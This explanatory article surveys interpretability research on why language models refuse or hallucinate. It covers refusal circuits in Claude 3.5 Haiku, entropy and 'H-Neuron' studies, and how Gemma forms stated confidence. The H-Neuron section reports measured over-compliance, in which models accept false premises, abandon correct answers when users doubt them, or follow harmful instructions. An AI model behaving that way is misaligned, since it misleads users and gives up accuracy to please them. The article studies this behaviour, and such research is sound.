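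## The circuit behind "I don't know" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A sparse autoencoder can find a direction that is active on unfamiliar names, but it doesn't show what activated that direction or how it leads to a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues tried to trace these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku and concluded that the chat model declines to answer by default, unless features for familiar subjects suppress that default. If a famous name suppresses it when the model lacks the requested fact, the model may make up an answer. The evidence comes from a handful of prompts, and much of it depends on an approximation of the model.

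### Replacing the MLPs with readable features

Most MLP neurons respond to many unrelated things, so a diagram of which neuron affects which would be nearly impossible to read. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs with sparse features.

Because a transcoder predicts an MLP's output instead of reconstructing a hidden state, its features stand in for a step of the computation. In the cross-layer version, each feature takes its input at one layer and can add to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

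$$z^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{m}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{dec}^{k \to \ell}\, z^{k}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, $z^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{m}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. Training reduces the difference between the predicted and true outputs at every layer and penalizes active features.

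Letting features contribute to later layers shortens the chains researchers have to follow. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues first used a separate transcoder for each layer and saw a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter chain is easier to read, but if the original network builds up its representation of Copenhagen layer by layer, the shorter chain hides that.

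The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token. Its imitation is far from perfect, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, and such errors can add up from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in a smaller, 18-layer model with its best transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. (They had left out prompts where the model was wrong or at least 80% confident, so this was a fairly hard test.)

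For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore run the real model, record how far each predicted MLP output is from the true one, and add the difference through an error node. They also copy the model's attention patterns (its attention weights), because the transcoder doesn't replace attention. These corrections make the network reproduce the model's activations and logits exactly, but only on that prompt. The network could still reach the same output through different computations from the model's.

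### Tracing an output back to the prompt

Ameisen and colleagues also fix the scaling factors that normalise the hidden states. With these and the attention patterns fixed, the direct effects of features on one another are linear, and the input to a feature $t$ is a simple sum:

$$h_t = \sum_s z_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $z_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined strength of all direct paths from it to $t$. For example, an earlier feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of −2 contributes −8. Feature $t$ becomes active only if the sum passes its threshold. Input tokens and error nodes contribute to the sum too.

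An attribution graph shows these contributions for one output token. Its nodes are the active features, input tokens, error nodes and most likely output tokens, and its edges are the contributions between them. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back from the output ends if it reaches one.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, which explain 20% less of the behaviour. They then label the remaining features, mostly by looking at texts on which each one is active, and manually group those with similar roles. A label such as "can't answer" refers to one of these groups. The final diagram has only a few boxes and arrows, so it leaves out a great deal.

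The graph describes the corrected imitation, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, they hold a group of features in the real model at a multiple of its normal activity and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. They chose the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so the results couldn't influence those choices. But the procedure forces features within the altered layers to respond as predicted, which guarantees some agreement with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's replies.

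### Declining by default

Lindsey and colleagues traced what produced the first token of the model's apology when it was asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. Features related to sports pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of features labelled "can't answer" pushed it more strongly towards apologising. In other texts, the "can't answer" features are active where the assistant questions the premise of a request or says it lacks the information to answer.

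These features received direct input from features that are active on chat prompts in general, not from anything specific to Batkin. The model therefore seems biased towards declining even before the subject of the question has any effect.

A group of "unknown name" features strengthened this effect. They received input from the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and from a feature that responds to first names in general. Since any first name would provide some of this input, the network seems to treat names as unfamiliar unless other features indicate otherwise.

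Without the chat format, the model guesses "pickleball," which fits this account. Guessing is reasonable in plain text, where the name of some sport is the most likely continuation, but chat training discourages it. Connecting the refusal features to the chat format would be a simple way to do this, though a graph of the finished model can't show how the connection formed.

### How a familiar name switches the default off

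If the "can't answer" features are on by default, something must suppress them when the model answers a question. An ordinary attribution graph includes only active features, so it can't show what suppressed an inactive one. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as a serious limitation of the method. To explain why a model didn't refuse, researchers have to know which of tens of millions of inactive features to look for. Here, they compared the Jordan and Batkin prompts and looked at features active on at least one of them.

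On the Jordan prompt, all the "can't answer" features were inactive or weaker than on the Batkin prompt. Features labelled "known entity" and "known answer" inhibited them. These inhibiting features received input from features specific to Michael Jordan.

The invented numbers below show how this could work for a single "can't answer" feature that is active whenever its total input is above zero.

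| Subject | Input from chat format | Input from "unknown name" | Input from "known answer" | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | +5 | +3 | 0 | +8 | Model declines |
| Michael Jordan | +5 | 0 | −9 | −4 | Model answers |

Other pathways determine which answer the model gives. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features specific to Jordan and general "say a sport" features, which respond to the word "sport", both promoted the answer "Basketball". Ameisen and colleagues found the same two pathways in their 18-layer model, which completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% probability. Suppressing the features at the start of either pathway strongly affected the answer's logit but had less effect on the other pathway.

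Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by boosting the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin prompt. The model stopped apologising and named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. One would expect this if the boost removed the block on answering but supplied no facts about Batkin, leaving only the general "say a sport" pathway.

They also suppressed the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt. The model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". It may have expressed its uncertainty this way because the prompt asked for a one-word answer. The effect was less clear than on the Batkin prompt, perhaps because the features specific to Jordan were still promoting "Basketball".

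Lindsey and colleagues were surprised that boosting the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model refuse. Their circuit could still be correct. In the invented example, restoring the +3 from "unknown name" would raise Jordan's total only to −1, because the "known answer" features would still inhibit the refusal. But the result suggests that the "unknown name" features have limited influence when the subject is famous. Most of the other interventions on the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features agreed with their circuit.

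### A famous name without the fact

The circuit does not check whether the model has the particular fact requested. This could explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write but declined to name one by Josh Batson.

On the Batson prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found much the same circuit as on the Batkin prompt. The "can't answer" features were active and received input from the chat format and from two features that appeared to represent unknown names. None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt was active. When the researchers activated these features, the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features weakened and the model made up an answer. The effect grew as the researchers increased the activation.

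On the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active without any intervention, though less so than for Jordan. They inhibited both the "unknown name" and the "can't answer" features. Even weak activity could be enough to do this, since in the invented example an input of −6 instead of −9 would still bring the total below zero. When Lindsey and colleagues substantially suppressed these "known answer" and "known entity" features, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and eventually the model declined to name a paper.

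"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" attributes the wrong answer to the model recognising Karpathy's name, which weakened the default refusal even though the model couldn't name one of his papers. The model then made a plausible guess, naming a famous deep learning paper for a well-known deep learning researcher. This is similar to saying that Obama was born in Chicago.

The Karpathy case also raises doubts about the label "known answer". Lindsey and colleagues identified these features on a prompt where the model knew both the person and the requested fact, so that prompt couldn't show which of the two mattered. Several of the features were also active when the model recognized Karpathy but didn't know the requested fact, so they seem to depend at least partly on how familiar the subject is. Their weaker activity could mean that they also respond to the missing fact, or that Karpathy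 is less famous than Jordan. Asking for a fact the model does know about Karpathy would help to separate these possibilities. If the features were much more active on that question, they would have to depend on more than his name.

Lindsey and colleagues are similarly cautious about calling this self-knowledge. They write that the model may just be using the people or things in the question to guess what it probably knows, and they see the Karpathy error as some evidence for this. They also suggest that more advanced models may have more sophisticated circuits. The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku may therefore be a poor guide to the much more capable Claude models Anthropic has released since.

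Permanently suppressing the "known answer" features could prevent such errors, but it could also disrupt correct answers, as the same kind of intervention did with the one about Jordan. A milder setting might block the false answer about Karpathy and keep the true one about Jordan. Testing this would require asking many questions of both kinds and counting the errors prevented and the correct answers lost.

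### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and acknowledge that the examples are biased towards cases that suited their tools. We therefore can't infer from the Batkin and Karpathy prompts how often refusals or hallucinations in Claude 3.5 Haiku arise in this way. If the method works best on simple mechanisms, the successful cases will also make the model look simpler than it is.

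The interventions are only a rough test of the circuit. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once and looked at the direction of the effect. Ameisen and colleagues say they typically tried the intervention at different layers and used the layer with the largest effect. This helps find where a group of features matters, but it makes the reported effects larger than those at a typical layer. Claude 3.5 Haiku also required strong interventions, which is another reason for caution.

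Ameisen and colleagues tested more generally whether the graphs predict what happens in the real model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. They also made the same changes in the corrected imitation and in the real model. The effects were still similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A single link in a circuit is therefore easier to trust than a long chain from a name to a refusal. The changes in Claude's replies support the two ends of the chain, but there could be other steps in between.

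Another problem is that the method copies the attention patterns from the real run, so a graph can show what information moved from the name to the reply but not why the model attended to the name. Ameisen and colleagues also kept the attention patterns fixed in their intervention experiments. If an unfamiliar name changes a model's behaviour partly by changing where the model attends, this method will miss that part of the effect.

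### Comparing Claude with Gemma

Ferrando and colleagues found that their known and unknown entity latents changed how much later heads in Gemma 2 2B attended to a name. The same might happen in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but its attribution graphs would not show it. The two accounts could easily describe different parts of a similar process. An unfamiliar name might both reduce the recall of facts and leave a default refusal in place.

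Both studies found separate features for familiar and unfamiliar names, and in both, altering those features could change whether a model answered. The studies used different kinds of dictionary and models from different companies, so their agreement is unlikely to result from a peculiarity of one model or method.

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) provides further evidence that the unknown entity latent affects refusals. It repeats the published steering at a strength of 400, the lower end of the original range, and reports that refusals for lack of knowledge rose from 132 to 316 out of 400 replies. The original method, which searches for typical refusal phrases, would have counted 369 refusals among the same steered replies, so part of the effect came from the scoring, but most of it remained under the stricter scoring.

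About a third of the refusals, with or without steering, rejected the question's subject or premise, for instance by claiming that the subject didn't exist. Claude's "can't answer" features are also active for both rejected premises and missing information. The steered model may therefore have a similar stage between the unfamiliar name and the refusal, but counting replies can't establish this.

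The main new claim in Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude is that the chat format favours a refusal by default, and the known signal has to remove it. Ferrando and colleagues showed that an unknown signal can cause a refusal, which is compatible with a model that answers unless something stops it. Lindsey and colleagues also identify a separate group of "can't answer" features between the names and the reply, and they trace a hallucination that occurred without any intervention.

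In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown signal had the stronger effect on refusals, while in Claude 3.5 Haiku the known signal did. This may be a real difference between the models, but Ferrando and colleagues' very strong steering of Gemma also covered the end of the user's message, so it may have acted on the refusal more directly. A fair comparison would require similar interventions at similar positions.

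### Is declining the default in other models?

Some chat models behave as if answering were the default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined to answer 147. It declined only questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of these questions mentioned a year. It answered all 153 obscure questions about earlier events, and got about two thirds of them wrong.

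Kazei wrote many of the questions about recent events to elicit refusals, so the number of refusals doesn't mean much. But the model refused none of the obscure older questions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it refuses by default unless the subject is familiar. Something in the question, such as a recent year, seems to trigger refusals in this model. Kazei also looked for a distinct feature behind the false answers and found none, which would make sense if the model produced them through its ordinary answering process with a fact missing.

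The difference may come from training after the initial stage of text prediction. Kazei points out that Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it had answered confidently but wrongly, while the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. This explanation would also fit Ferrando and colleagues' observation that Llama 3.1 8B already refused most questions about unknown subjects. But the models differ in many other ways, so this training may not be the cause.

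Lindsey and colleagues studied the Batkin refusal through its first token, and Kazei's steering experiments show a further difficulty with this method. A circuit traced from the first word of an apology may explain how the apology starts without explaining why the model completes the refusal. In Qwen3-1.7B, pushing the hidden state in a suitable direction could make every reply begin like a refusal, but only about a third of the replies became actual refusals. The rest went back to answering the question. In Gemma 2 2B, the share that continued as refusals was 87% with a very strong push and 30% to 40% with a weaker one.

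### Repeating the analysis with open tools

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's activations, but they can apply the same method to open models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a free library that builds attribution graphs and runs interventions on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Users need a set of transcoders for the model they study. The website Neuronpedia lets people create graphs for some models without writing code.

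Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, writing with researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and the interpretability company Goodfire, report that such tools have reproduced many of the original findings. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" activated features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin", as a similar prompt had in Claude. They also found that error nodes often keep researchers from tracing a computation further, and they stress that a graph explains a single prompt rather than a general procedure. Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes a range of years with a later year, and concluded that the method found real structure but might divide up a computation differently than the model does. These examples support circuit tracing as a method, but they don't test the refusal circuit.

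One informal re-test did use Jordan and Batkin. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the forum post that also compared English with Arabic, ran it on the base model, which had no chat training and therefore no default refusal to remove. The model's most likely completion for Batkin was "golf", at 12.1%. Boosting 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the most likely completion. With a boost two and a half times as strong, the probability of "basketball" fell to 1.6% and the completions stopped making sense.

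This effect differs from the one in Claude. When Lindsey and colleagues boosted features that indicate a known answer, Claude named a seemingly random sport. The features boosted in the Gemma experiment included any that were specific to Jordan, so they may have carried information about basketball over to Batkin.

The experiment also shows why random controls are important. Removing the 4,697 features from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, but removing the same number of random features lowered it by about 29 points on average. The first drop may therefore have come from the size of the intervention rather than the particular features, so it isn't strong evidence that those features matter.

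A closer replication would use an open chat model that reliably declines questions about unknown people. Researchers could check whether features for the chat format activate the model's refusal features on many prompts, and whether features for familiar subjects suppress those refusal features more than random features do. Asking about obscure facts the model doesn't know about famous people would test the explanation of the Karpathy error, which so far is based on a single prompt.

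### Features that lower the likeliest token

The refusal circuit affects whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers at all. Lindsey and colleagues also found features that they suspect regulate the model's confidence in its output, or how strongly it favours one answer over others. These features are active just before a particular token is likely to appear, but they lower that token's logit. When the model was about to complete a sentence with "Austin", for instance, one feature lowered the logit for "Austin" while others raised it. They often saw such features in late layers, but they are unsure of the features' exact role, why they are so common, and why they are prominent only in those layers.

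## Single neurons that change confidence or predict hallucination

Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make the most likely token less likely, but Lindsey and colleagues could not say exactly what these features do. In smaller open models, researchers have traced a similar effect to individual neurons. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last layer that make a model's predictions more or less confident while hardly changing which token is most likely. Other researchers have since looked for H-Neurons, their name for neurons whose activity predicts false answers.

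### Shrinking every logit at once

A neuron is one entry in the vector that an MLP computes between its two weight matrices. Its output weights set the fixed direction in which it writes to the residual stream, and its activation determines how much it adds along that direction. For a neuron in the last layer, researchers can see which tokens it promotes by multiplying this direction by the unembedding matrix, which turns the final hidden state into logits.

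This calculation shows that a few neurons add nearly the same amount to every logit. That barely changes the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Yet these neurons have unusually large output weights. Training penalises large weights, so the neurons are probably useful in some other way. Gurnee and colleagues had earlier found them in GPT-2 models and named them entropy neurons. Entropy is high when a prediction spreads probability over many tokens and low when one token has most of it.

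Stolfo and colleagues explain their effect through normalisation. Just before the unembedding, the model subtracts the mean of the hidden state's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Leaving out some learned parameters, this is

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(x) + \epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Entropy neurons write into directions that the unembedding nearly ignores. In GPT-2 Small, whose hidden states have 768 entries, there are about a dozen such directions. Writing there makes the hidden state longer without favouring any token, and the division then shrinks everything, including the parts that do affect the logits. If a neuron adds a perpendicular vector as long as the existing hidden state, the sum is 1.41 times as long, and the differences between logits shrink by about 29%.

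The invented example below shows what happens to three candidate tokens when the divisor doubles.

| Token | Score before division | Probability after dividing by 2 | Probability after dividing by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 6 | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| baseball | 4 | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| golf | 2 | 9.0% | 18.6% |

The ranking stays the same, but the entropy rises from 0.83 to 1.02, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three tokens. A less active entropy neuron sharpens the distribution.

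### Freezing the normalisation

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed on ordinary web text. (The loss is the negative log-probability of the token that actually came next.) They then repeated the ablation but kept the divisor at its original value, so that the neuron could affect the logits only directly. The share of the effect that passes through normalisation is

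$$1 - \frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}}$$

If an ablation changes the loss by 0.010 normally and by 0.002 with the divisor frozen, for example, the share is 80%.

For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, freezing the divisor made no significant difference. For the entropy neurons, about 80% of the effect passed through normalisation in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% did in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training explain the gap.

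A more drastic test is to remove the normalisation. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced the varying divisors in GPT-2 models with fixed numbers, one at a time, and trained the models briefly after each change. They report that GPT-2's confidence neurons are inactive in the resulting models, as expected from the explanation. The models still predicted text almost as well, so they don't seem to depend much on this way of regulating confidence. However, the largest one became extremely overconfident on a few unusual sequences. The loss of a safeguard against confident errors could explain this, but the sequences also contained tokens that were missing from the extra training text.

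### Hedging on repeated text

Stolfo and colleagues studied one entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small, number 2378 in the last layer. When a passage of 100 tokens appears twice in a row, the model can copy from the first occurrence and becomes very sure of each next token. When the researchers capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first occurrence, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. With short repeated phrases in natural text, it fell by up to 20%. The neuron therefore keeps the model from becoming too sure that the repetition will continue. This makes correct predictions slightly worse but avoids very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B showed the same pattern.

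The neuron depends on induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. Forcing the most important induction head to attend only to the first token cut the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. But replacing the head's output with its average during repetition, which removes most information about the particular token, left the activation at about 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond mainly to repetition, whichever token the model is about to copy.

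*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) also links entropy neurons to copying. It reports that ablating them in models of up to 8 billion parameters changed whether the models relied on stored knowledge or on the prompt, and concludes that the neurons inhibit copying from the prompt. Rescaling the logits can't change which token is most likely, so if the most likely answer changed, the neurons must also have acted in some other way.

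### Neurons that follow token frequency

If a model has no idea which token comes next, its best guess is to give each token a probability that matches how often it appears in text generally. In Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, Stolfo and colleagues found that less confident predictions tended to be closer to these frequencies. They then found neurons in the last layer that move predictions towards or away from these frequencies, and called them token-frequency neurons.

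These neurons raise or lower each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency, which, unlike a change of scale, can change the ranking of tokens. If "the" is a thousand times as common as "basketball", adding 0.1 times the log frequency to each logit doubles the odds of "the" relative to "basketball", since $1000^{0.1} \approx 2$.

Stolfo and colleagues used a test similar to freezing the divisor. They ablated a neuron, restored the part of the logits along the frequency direction, and measured how much of the effect on the loss remained. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, the frequency direction accounted for about 60% of the effect of some neurons.

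One of these neurons in Pythia 410M lowers the model's confidence by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. The model predicts common tokens more often than they occur, so suppressing them brings its output closer to the real token frequencies.

### Sharpness is not a judgement of correctness

These experiments are good evidence that some neurons control how sharp a prediction is, but they don't show that the neurons represent whether an answer is true. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the next token of a web page, and a page can contain falsehoods or continue in several reasonable ways. Neuron 2378 can also reduce large losses just by being active where the model tends to be overconfident, such as in repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is only a rough proxy for confidence and leave question answering to later work. If a model answers that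 Obama was born in Chicago, an entropy neuron could make "Chicago" less probable, but rescaling alone couldn't put "Honolulu" ahead of it.

Entropy neurons may not explain why chat models differ from base models in their confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after chat training, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar output weights. It concludes that these neurons cannot account for the difference in confidence, which is slightly too strong, because chat training could change how active the neurons are without changing their output weights.

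Conversely, a model can represent its uncertainty in a form that has little influence on its output. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) identifies a direction in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct that tracks the entropy of the model's predictions. Steering along this direction across a range of 0.93 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms) changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats on chats and 0.06 on web text. A representation of surprise affected the entropy much more. The test used only 16 texts.

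### Neurons that predict false answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, started from false answers instead of unusual weights. They put trivia questions to six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, sampling ten answers to each question. They kept 1,000 questions with ten right answers and 1,000 with ten wrong ones, leaving out questions the model declined. For every neuron, they then calculated its contribution to its MLP's output at a given token:

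$$\text{contribution}_j = \frac{\lVert h^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $h^{(j)}$ is the vector that neuron $j$ writes and $h$ is the whole output. They averaged this separately over the tokens that contained the answer itself, such as a person's name, and over the rest of the reply.

Next, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish the answer tokens of false replies from everything else. They used an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes most weights to exactly zero. The H-Neurons are those that kept a positive weight, so a larger contribution from one of them raises the classifier's score for a false answer. They make up between 0.01 and 0.35 per thousand neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, this is about 35 neurons out of 348,160.

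Gao and colleagues tested each classifier on single answers to new questions and compared it with a classifier that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They balanced the test sets, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the range of accuracies across the six models.

| New questions | H-Neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 70% to 84% | 56% to 68% |
| Questions from web searches | 63% to 72% | 53% to 60% |
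| Biomedical questions | 66% to 76% | 53% to 67% |
| Questions about invented things | 43% to 97% | 51% to 81% |

The H-Neurons clearly contain information about errors, and it carries over from trivia to biomedical questions, though classifiers using these neurons still misclassify about a quarter to a third of the biomedical answers. Results vary most on questions about invented things, where the H-Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B scored 43%, worse than guessing, while random neurons in Mistral 7B scored 81%. A model should decline to answer a question about an invented medicine, so this test may partly measure how easily a classifier can distinguish a refusal from an answer.

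### Scaling the neurons and over-compliance

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3. They expected this to affect over-compliance, their term for a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. They measured how often the models accepted a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), adopted false information from the prompt, abandoned a right answer when the user doubted it, or followed a harmful instruction.

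All four behaviours generally became more common as the scaling factor increased. On average, compliance rose by about 3 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and by 2.4 in the larger ones. The increase wasn't always steady. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, the tendency to give in to a doubtful user rose and then fell.

Gao and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result of it. This could explain why a model answers when it lacks the fact, but it doesn't fully fit how they chose the neurons. The models had answered in both the right and the wrong cases, so a neuron that only promoted answering should have been active in both. Such a neuron may have to contribute more when no fact is available, or the set may mix neurons with different roles. One of the four measures is also ambiguous, because the prompt supplied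 false information and asked the model to answer from it, so a model that did so was following instructions.

### A signal from before chat training

To find out when the H-Neurons form, Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers from the chat models, unchanged, to the corresponding base models. The AUROC was above chance for all six models on trivia, web-search and biomedical questions, and exceeded 0.86 on trivia for the two Mistral models. Chat training also changed the weights of these neurons less than those of most others, though the difference was often modest in the Gemma and Llama models.

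The signal therefore seems to form during the initial training on text prediction, as the entity latents that Ferrando and colleagues found in base models probably do. But this result concerns detection, so it doesn't show that the neurons promote compliance in base models. Chat training may have given an existing signal new effects.

### Retests in 2026

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) repeated the search on six kinds of task in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two of which Gao and colleagues had also studied. The classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.783 on the kind of task they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains. However, several of their tasks ask for a label, such as the sentiment of a financial sentence or whether code has a security flaw, and most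 people wouldn't call a wrong label a hallucination. Transfer was best between law and science, which Vaddi and Vaddi attribute to similar reasoning, but both tasks are multiple choice, so the shared format could also explain it. These results show limits to how well H-Neurons generalize, but they don't contradict the transfer that Gao and colleagues found between sets of factual questions.

Vaddi and Vaddi also scaled the neurons' activations in three of the models. Switching the neurons off changed the rate of wrong answers by only 0.2 percentage points, and tripling their activations had a similarly small effect. Neither change was statistically significant. Gao and colleagues measured compliance rather than factual accuracy, so both results could be right, but scaling these neurons doesn't look like a simple way to prevent false answers.

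It is also unclear whether the selected neurons are special. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, examined Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. With only nine neurons, they detected Gemma's wrong trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.811. But when several neurons' activations rise and fall together, an L1 penalty tends to keep one neuron and discard the rest, and small differences in the data can decide which one it keeps. Of the 22 neurons selected for Gemma across three datasets, 19 correlated above 0.7 with neurons outside the selection. Repeating the selection on resampled data often gave a different set, and no neuron appeared in the sets for all three datasets. H-Neurons do help detect wrong answers, but a list of them is only one of many that would work about as well.

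When Cavus and colleagues switched off the nine neurons, Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. They interpret their result as a causal effect beyond that of random neurons, but the difference is only one point, and their significance test compared the altered model with the unmodified one, not with this control. The drop is also hard to interpret because their scoring counts refusals as wrong. If the neurons do promote compliance, switching them off could make the model refuse more often, which would lower its accuracy even if it made up fewer answers. Counting refusals and false answers separately would help show whether this happened.

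## How a model produces the confidence it states

Entropy neurons change how concentrated a model's next-token probabilities are, but most users never see them. They can only ask the model how sure it is, and the model writes a number or a phrase such as "Highly likely". To find out where this rating comes from, researchers have intervened on hidden states at points between the answer and the rating. The most detailed results come from Gemma 3 27B. Studies of smaller models help explain why stated confidence is often too high.

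### Stored or worked out on demand

Kumaran and colleagues compared two hypotheses. The just-in-time hypothesis is that a model works out its confidence only when it has to state it. The cached retrieval hypothesis is that the model estimates its confidence while processing the answer, stores the estimate in a hidden state next to the answer, and retrieves it later. Cached retrieval would resemble fact recall in GPT-2, where early layers gather information at the last token of a name and later layers fetch some of it.

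Suppose the question is what a hare's nest is called, and Gemma has answered "form". The rating prompt begins with a statement that Gemma will see a question and an answer it gave earlier. The question and answer follow, then a line break, then instructions that list ten classes from "No chance" (0% to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90% to 100%). The prompt ends with the word "Confidence" and a colon, where Gemma produces the rating.

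Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the line break can't depend on the instructions that follow it. If changing this hidden state changes the rating, then something relevant to the rating formed there before the model processed those instructions.

This has two limits. First, the opening sentence identifies the text as Gemma's own earlier answer, which might be enough to prompt an evaluation. Second, Gemma is processing a finished answer rather than generating one. Kumaran and colleagues point out that a transformer computes the same hidden states in both cases if the preceding text is the same. But Gemma originally generated its answers under a prompt that put the confidence instructions first, so the preceding text was different.

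### Following the rating through Gemma

To steer the rating, Kumaran and colleagues used the difference between Gemma's average hidden state for 25 answers it had rated "Almost certain" and its average for 25 it had rated "No chance" as a direction. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. The vector they added was 6% or 15% as long as the hidden state, whereas the one Ferrando and colleagues used to steer Gemma 2 2B was about twice as long as the hidden state.

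Steering at the line break worked best at layers 21 to 25, while steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35. This order fits the model forming a confidence estimate at the line break and moving it to the colon later. If nothing related to confidence had existed before the colon, steering at the line break should have had no effect.

Steering also had no effect at the colon just before the answer, and neither did patching or ablation, even though the hidden state there produces the answer's first token. Gemma's rating therefore doesn't seem to come from that state.

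The stronger steering pushed the hidden states at the line break slightly outside their natural range, although Kumaran and colleagues argue that their interventions kept the states within it. The altered states had a cosine similarity of 0.992 to 0.994 with the originals, while 90% of natural pairs fell between 0.998 and 1.000. But a similar change one token later had no effect on the rating, so general disruption can't explain the result.

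Steering shows that a direction can affect the rating, but not that the model normally uses it. In the patching experiment, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which removed Gemma's information about what the answer was. High ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring the hidden state at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. For example, if a rating had fallen from 85% to 5%, this would raise it to about 24%. Restoring the next token's hidden state recovered nothing. The hidden state at the line break therefore holds some of the information behind the rating.

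Replacing the line break's hidden state with an average over high- and low-confidence trials partly disrupted the ratings, again most strongly around layer 25. Some of Gemma's ratings depend on the line break, but other positions or layers can partly compensate for its loss.

The hidden state at the line break appears to carry information about confidence as well as the content of the answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by transplanting that state from one question to another. States from low-confidence trials lowered high ratings, and states from high-confidence trials raised low ratings, by more than transplants between trials with similar ratings did. The effect peaked at layer 26. If the state held only the answer's content, and later layers computed how well it fit the question, a transplant from any other question should have been equally disruptive.

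This rules out the possibility that the line break carries only the answer, but it doesn't establish exactly what the transplanted signal represents. For instance, if Gemma gave higher ratings to answers about familiar subjects, transplanting a familiarity signal would have the same effect.

Finally, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between positions to trace the route. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, and blocked attention in 12 layers at a time.

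| Blocked path | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon to the token after the line break (control) | about 10% | – |
| Final colon to the question and answer | about 10% | – |
| Final colon to the line break | about 21% | 30 to 36 |
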